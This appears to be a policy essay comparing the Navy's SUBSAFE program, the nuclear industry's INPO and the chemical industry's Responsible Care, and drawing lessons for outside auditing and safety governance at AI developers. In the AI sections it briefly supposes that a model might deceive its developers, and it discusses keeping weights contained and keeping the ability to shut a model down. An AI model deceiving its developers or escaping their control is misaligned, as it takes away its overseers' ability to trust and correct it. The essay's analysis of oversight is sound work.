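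Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy wanted to shorten overhauls during the Cold War, so the Chief of Naval Operations approved a reduced overhaul for Scorpion and put off its SUBSAFE inspections. The Navy also hadn't made the changes to the valves and the emergency surfacing system that it considered necessary after Thresher. The cause of the loss is still disputed, and the missing work may not have been responsible, so Scorpion is weaker evidence for the program than it first appears. Leveson considers an explosion of one of Scorpion's own torpedoes most likely, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to something SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

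If Scorpion doesn't count against SUBSAFE for that reason, the same standard should apply to the earlier losses. The Navy lost three submarines in the roughly 18 years between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE. Cochino sank in 1949 after battery explosions, and Stickleback sank in 1958 after a collision. Only Thresher was clearly the kind of loss SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. At one such loss every 18 years, the Navy could have expected about 2.8 in the next 50 years, and the chance of none would have been about 6 percent. But a rate estimated from a single loss is very unreliable. If the true rate was one every 36 years, the chance of 50 years without a loss would have been about 25 percent.

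Better technology could also explain part of the improvement. After Thresher, the Navy redesigned the emergency surfacing system and let crews close seawater valves from a central panel. SUBSAFE required such changes, but another organization might have gained much of the benefit by copying the hardware alone. Newer technology was not enough by itself, though, since the Soviet and Russian navies have lost seven nuclear submarines, including one they scuttled.

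The record is even weaker evidence for giving the safety office separate authority. The office became an independent organization only in September 1985, after the program's first 22 years, in which no certified submarine was lost.

An accident in 2005 is more direct evidence that the hulls are sound. USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain, which badly damaged its bow and killed one crew member. The hull didn't flood, the emergency surfacing system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. The collision was a serious failure of navigation, which SUBSAFE doesn't cover, but it tested the hull and the surfacing system, which the program is supposed to protect.

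### Thirty-two years of false test results

For decades, the Navy's submarines contained some steel that had failed its tests. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, owned by Bradken since 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for hulls. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness test results for 32 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered more than 240 batches, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines.

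Many of the tests measured toughness at −100°F. Johnson (2020) reports in *Feds* that Thomas told an investigator she might have changed the results because she thought testing at such a low temperature was "a stupid requirement". Her engineering objection may have been reasonable, but SUBSAFE has a procedure for questioning requirements. By inventing passing results, she instead waived the requirement herself without anyone else knowing.

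The fraud came to light in May 2017, when the metallurgist due to replace Thomas noticed suspicious results. Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's management had known before then. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies. According to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020), the company admitted that it then held up the Navy's investigation by suggesting that the discrepancies were not due to fraud. By the time a judge sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison in 2022, the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts.

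SUBSAFE requires evidence that someone can verify, and someone could have caught the false results by comparing them with the foundry's internal records, as investigators later did. For most of those 32 years, either nobody with access to both made the comparison or nobody acted on it. A signed certificate is limited evidence of the steel's quality, especially if the person who signed it also controls the laboratory. Auditors who check only whether a file is complete will approve a forged one. The obvious remedy is to have someone else retest a random sample, or at least read the raw data.

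The case also makes SUBSAFE's record harder to interpret. Thirty submarines had operated with steel that might not have met the standard, but court documents did not allege that any of the parts had failed. The falsified tests did not change the number of submarines lost, so that number could not have revealed them.

### What an AI developer could copy

Leveson believes that most of SUBSAFE could work in private industry, and she points out that most of the companies and workers in the program are already private contractors. But these contractors follow the rules because their Navy contracts require it. Their compliance shows that companies can meet strict requirements when a customer insists, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would impose such requirements on itself.

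The Navy is the only buyer of American nuclear submarines and sends its own sailors to sea in them, so it has the power to refuse an unsafe one and strong reason to do so. AI developers have no comparable customer. Millions of people use their models without being able to inspect them, and the models might also harm people who don't use them.

The Navy has no commercial rival, but it did have a military one, and Cold War pressure led it to put off Scorpion's inspections. AI developers face commercial competition as well as arguments about a race with China. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, whereas a new submarine takes about five years to build. AI developers therefore have much less time to collect evidence about a model before the next one replaces it.

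Frequent rule changes hinder a safety program less than they seem to. The Navy changed its SUBSAFE requirements 37 times in their first 11 years, slightly more often than Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy. A committee of admirals and senior managers, including program managers, now approves or rejects changes to SUBSAFE policy.

The lack of a clear physical hazard is harder to overcome. Everyone on a submarine agrees that water in the engine room is dangerous, and a pressure test shows whether a pipe leaks. Some dangers from AI are similarly concrete, such as a working attack on a browser. But no comparable test can show that a model won't deceive its developers, so a rule that accepted only verifiable evidence would either block most releases or fail to cover that danger.

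An AI developer could begin with a scope as narrow as SUBSAFE's by aiming only to keep the model and its weights inside the company's systems and to always be able to shut the model down. Those are engineering problems, and staff can test many of the safeguards directly. The developer could also easily adopt re-entry control. Whoever switched off a safeguard would have to sign for it, and someone would have to test that it was working again before the system went back into use. These checks might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters much sooner.

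Outside checks of raw data would help guard against the kind of failure that happened at Bradken, and they don't depend on having a single customer. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a start. The yearly training would be easy to copy, and OpenAI could already use the Hugging Face break-in as a case study.

A company can create a separate authority, but that authority needs expert staff as well as formal power. From 1998 the Navy's submarine engineering command hired more than 1,000 engineers for a net gain of only 300, and Sullivan still worried whether it could keep providing adequate technical support. An AI developer would have to persuade some of its best researchers to set and enforce standards instead of building models. It would also have to pay and promote them independently of the product teams, to avoid the problem at NASA, where safety staff depended on the programs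 they checked.

The chief executive could still overrule them, as Lehman's executives overruled their chief risk officer and the Navy's top admiral put off Scorpion's inspections. A developer could at least require the chief executive to personally sign any decision to overrule them, attach the objections, and send it to the board before the release.

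## Industry self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

AI developers have no customer as powerful as the Navy, but competitors can agree to check one another. American nuclear and chemical companies both tried this after disasters, and the nuclear industry's record looks much better.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at one plant could ruin the owners of all the others.

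### How INPO inspects

INPO's formal structure makes it look dependent on the utilities it inspects. Members pay for it through dues, and their executives fill its board. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its budget that year was $81.6 million and about a third of its technical staff were on loan from the industry. But every company that runs an American commercial reactor has belonged from the start, so none has avoided inspection by staying out.

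The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site watching how people worked. INPO discouraged checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes.

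INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives, 26 of them at the time, in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The public doesn't see these grades, but the industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can read the inspection reports. If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership, which would make insurance hard to get. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), inspects plants separately and can shut them down.

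According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO now supplements its visits with continuous monitoring of data on equipment, power output and events, which lets executives compare their plants with the rest of the industry.

### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of this system came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the utility's directors. Austin (1988), a top executive at the utility, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

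In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found performance declining and supervisors unwilling to confront poor work. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. Its managers were defensive, so INPO wrote to the chief executive again and sent a team to check progress. Pate also met the chief executive privately. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors and warned of general complacency. INPO saw some improvement that October and raised the grade to 4.

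Late that year the utility hired six General Electric engineers to sit with the control-room shifts and make the operators more professional. The engineers took their concerns to the utility's managers without success, then reported the operators' conduct to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

The utility mainly blamed the operators, while INPO blamed headquarters. In August a committee of directors asked Pate for a briefing, and he told them management's basic approach had not changed and probably would not. In September INPO gave the plant the lowest grade again. When the inspectors presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked in effect why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganized.

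In December Pate insisted on seeing the company's interviews with staff, and the chief operating officer gave in after a long argument. Staff had described rubber-band fights, video games, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate's letter, dated January 11, 1988, came with copies for every director. He called the situation an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and objected that operators had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He also asked the chief executive to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. When Austin forwarded the letter, he accepted management's responsibility but wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned soon afterwards. The civil penalty that followed was the largest for a utility up to that time, according to the NRC (1988).

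INPO was willing to bypass executives whose company helped fund it and go to the company's directors. But Pate did not brief the directors until 32 months after INPO's inspectors had found the decline, and five months after the NRC had closed the plant. Until then, peer pressure had achieved little more than an improvement in the plant's rating from 5 to 4. The inspectors had seen that supervision was poor, but only people who sat with the operators every day exposed the sleeping.

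Pate also gave the board advice that complicates the case for independent safety staff. The utility was adding several layers of reviewers outside the normal chain of command, and he wanted fewer because he thought they would weaken the managers who were supposed to be accountable. He thought the operators' resentment of the General Electric engineers had probably made their behavior worse. He may have been right, but without those engineers the NRC might not have found out. A company can have both independent reviewers and accountable managers, as long as the managers don't treat safety as the reviewers' job.

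### Does INPO deserve the credit?

American reactors have improved a great deal since 1979. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have made at constant full power, and shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Industry leaders quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) gave INPO much of the credit, and one called the involvement of chief executives the key to its success.

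This claim is hard to check because every operator joined INPO at once, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty with self-policing in other concentrated industries in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Owners had a strong commercial reason to improve too, since a plant running at 91 percent of capacity sells about 44 percent more electricity than one running at 63 percent.

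These figures mostly measure everyday reliability, which may be a poor guide to the chance of a rare disaster. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, launched a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

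The program had more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

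King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, but members owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That amount is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for some mild ones, so one pound of the first counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

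Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test is weak here because few companies joined or left. The researchers were therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

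The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, improved faster than before, while members kept roughly their old pace. The program may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. If so, it could have reduced pollution even though a comparison of members with non-members would show no benefit.

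The inventory also missed some dangers. King and Lenox use DuPont as an example of a company with so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it would gain from joining regardless of what other companies did. But the inventory left out DuPont's growing releases of C8, because C8 was not on the government's list.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase would offset nearly four years of reductions. Companies may have joined because they already expected trouble with pollution, so one of the study's methods used conditions at a company's other plants to help isolate the effect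 of membership. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead its owner to join, but it shouldn't directly change emissions from the same owner's plant in Louisiana. This method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread between a company's plants, which is debatable.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership in the program prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method put the number prevented at only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction.

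Incentives may explain why Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbors. If that is the reason, the program helped companies do what was already in their interest but couldn't make them do much else.

### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require certification by independent auditors. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that a defender of the program responded to King and Lenox's findings that year by saying the program had replaced its old codes. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible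 Care.

The new requirement took effect in 2005, and companies had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. Two later studies detected no benefit, although the requirement had seemed to correct an obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after the change. Across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, it found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents.

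An earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) suggests a reason. The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but the company doesn't have to meet any particular level of emissions, so a plant that pollutes badly can pass if its procedures are good. In a draft of the accident study, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) suggest that companies were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, which would leave auditors little to improve.

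### Why the two programs might differ

King and Lenox attribute INPO's apparent success partly to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peach Bottom supports this, since the utility's managers resisted INPO for years but had to obey the NRC. The oil spill commission also insisted that self-policing can only supplement government. One of its examples was the SEC's voluntary program for supervising investment banks such as Lehman. The SEC's chairman declared the program "fundamentally flawed" and then ended it in 2008.

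INPO's inspections also went much deeper, because experienced operators watched their counterparts at work, while Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems. A utility that lost its INPO membership could lose its insurance, whereas a chemical company could leave its trade association and keep operating. The nuclear industry had only a few dozen operators, and for years they barely competed, which made it easier to tell one another about their mistakes.

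Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, but the chemical companies could partly protect theirs through public relations, while a reactor accident is much harder to explain away. A comparison of only two industries that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered most. But the disappointing results of certification suggest that outside auditors aren't enough when they have no standard for results to enforce.

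### What AI has so far

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a trade association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports safety research and publishes guidance, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This sharing resembles INPO's exchange of operating experience, but the Forum's founders did not give it inspectors, grades or a way to punish members. Those six companies don't include xAI or any Chinese developer.

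METR, which has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has come closer to inspection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May.

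Companies could previously require METR to submit some reports for approval. This time they could withhold non-public details but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits.

METR disclosed the limits of this arrangement. Any company could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor important to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It did both partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. INPO's president, by contrast, tells a meeting of chief executives which of them has the worst plant.

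In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent system of audits. Auditors would examine a whole company, including its security and the AI it uses internally, and publish, on a four-level scale, how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend soon for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Each finding would expire when the facts behind it changed.

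They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. (Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI systems and might gain work from such rules.)

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can publish | Who can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Member utilities | Grades and reports stay private, but the insurer can read the reports | INPO can suspend a member; the NRC can shut a plant |
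| Responsible Care since 2005 | Member companies | Members must disclose some environmental data | The association can expel a member |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | The Forum publishes guidance but no grades | Nobody |
| METR's 2026 pilot | METR; the companies provide model access | METR, without details that companies withhold | Nobody |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Undecided; they want alternatives to payment by the audited company | Auditors and companies, in summary or redacted form | Insurers and government buyers could require audits |

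METR says it relies mainly on donations, though AI companies have also given it free access to their models. Donations keep it from depending on fees, but they may not cover regular inspections of a whole industry. If developers hire their own auditors instead, an auditor who is too strict may lose the next contract.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator also backed these audits, so the result doesn't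 show that paying auditors differently would be enough by itself.

AI developers could copy the payment scheme by contributing to a common fund that somebody else controls. Compelling developers to comply is harder. California can fine a developer under SB 53, but no American agency can close an AI company's operations the way the NRC closed Peach Bottom. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and clarify whether insurers may exclude damage caused by AI from coverage. An insurer that had to pay for such damage would have reason to read an auditor's full report, as the nuclear industry's insurer reads INPO's.
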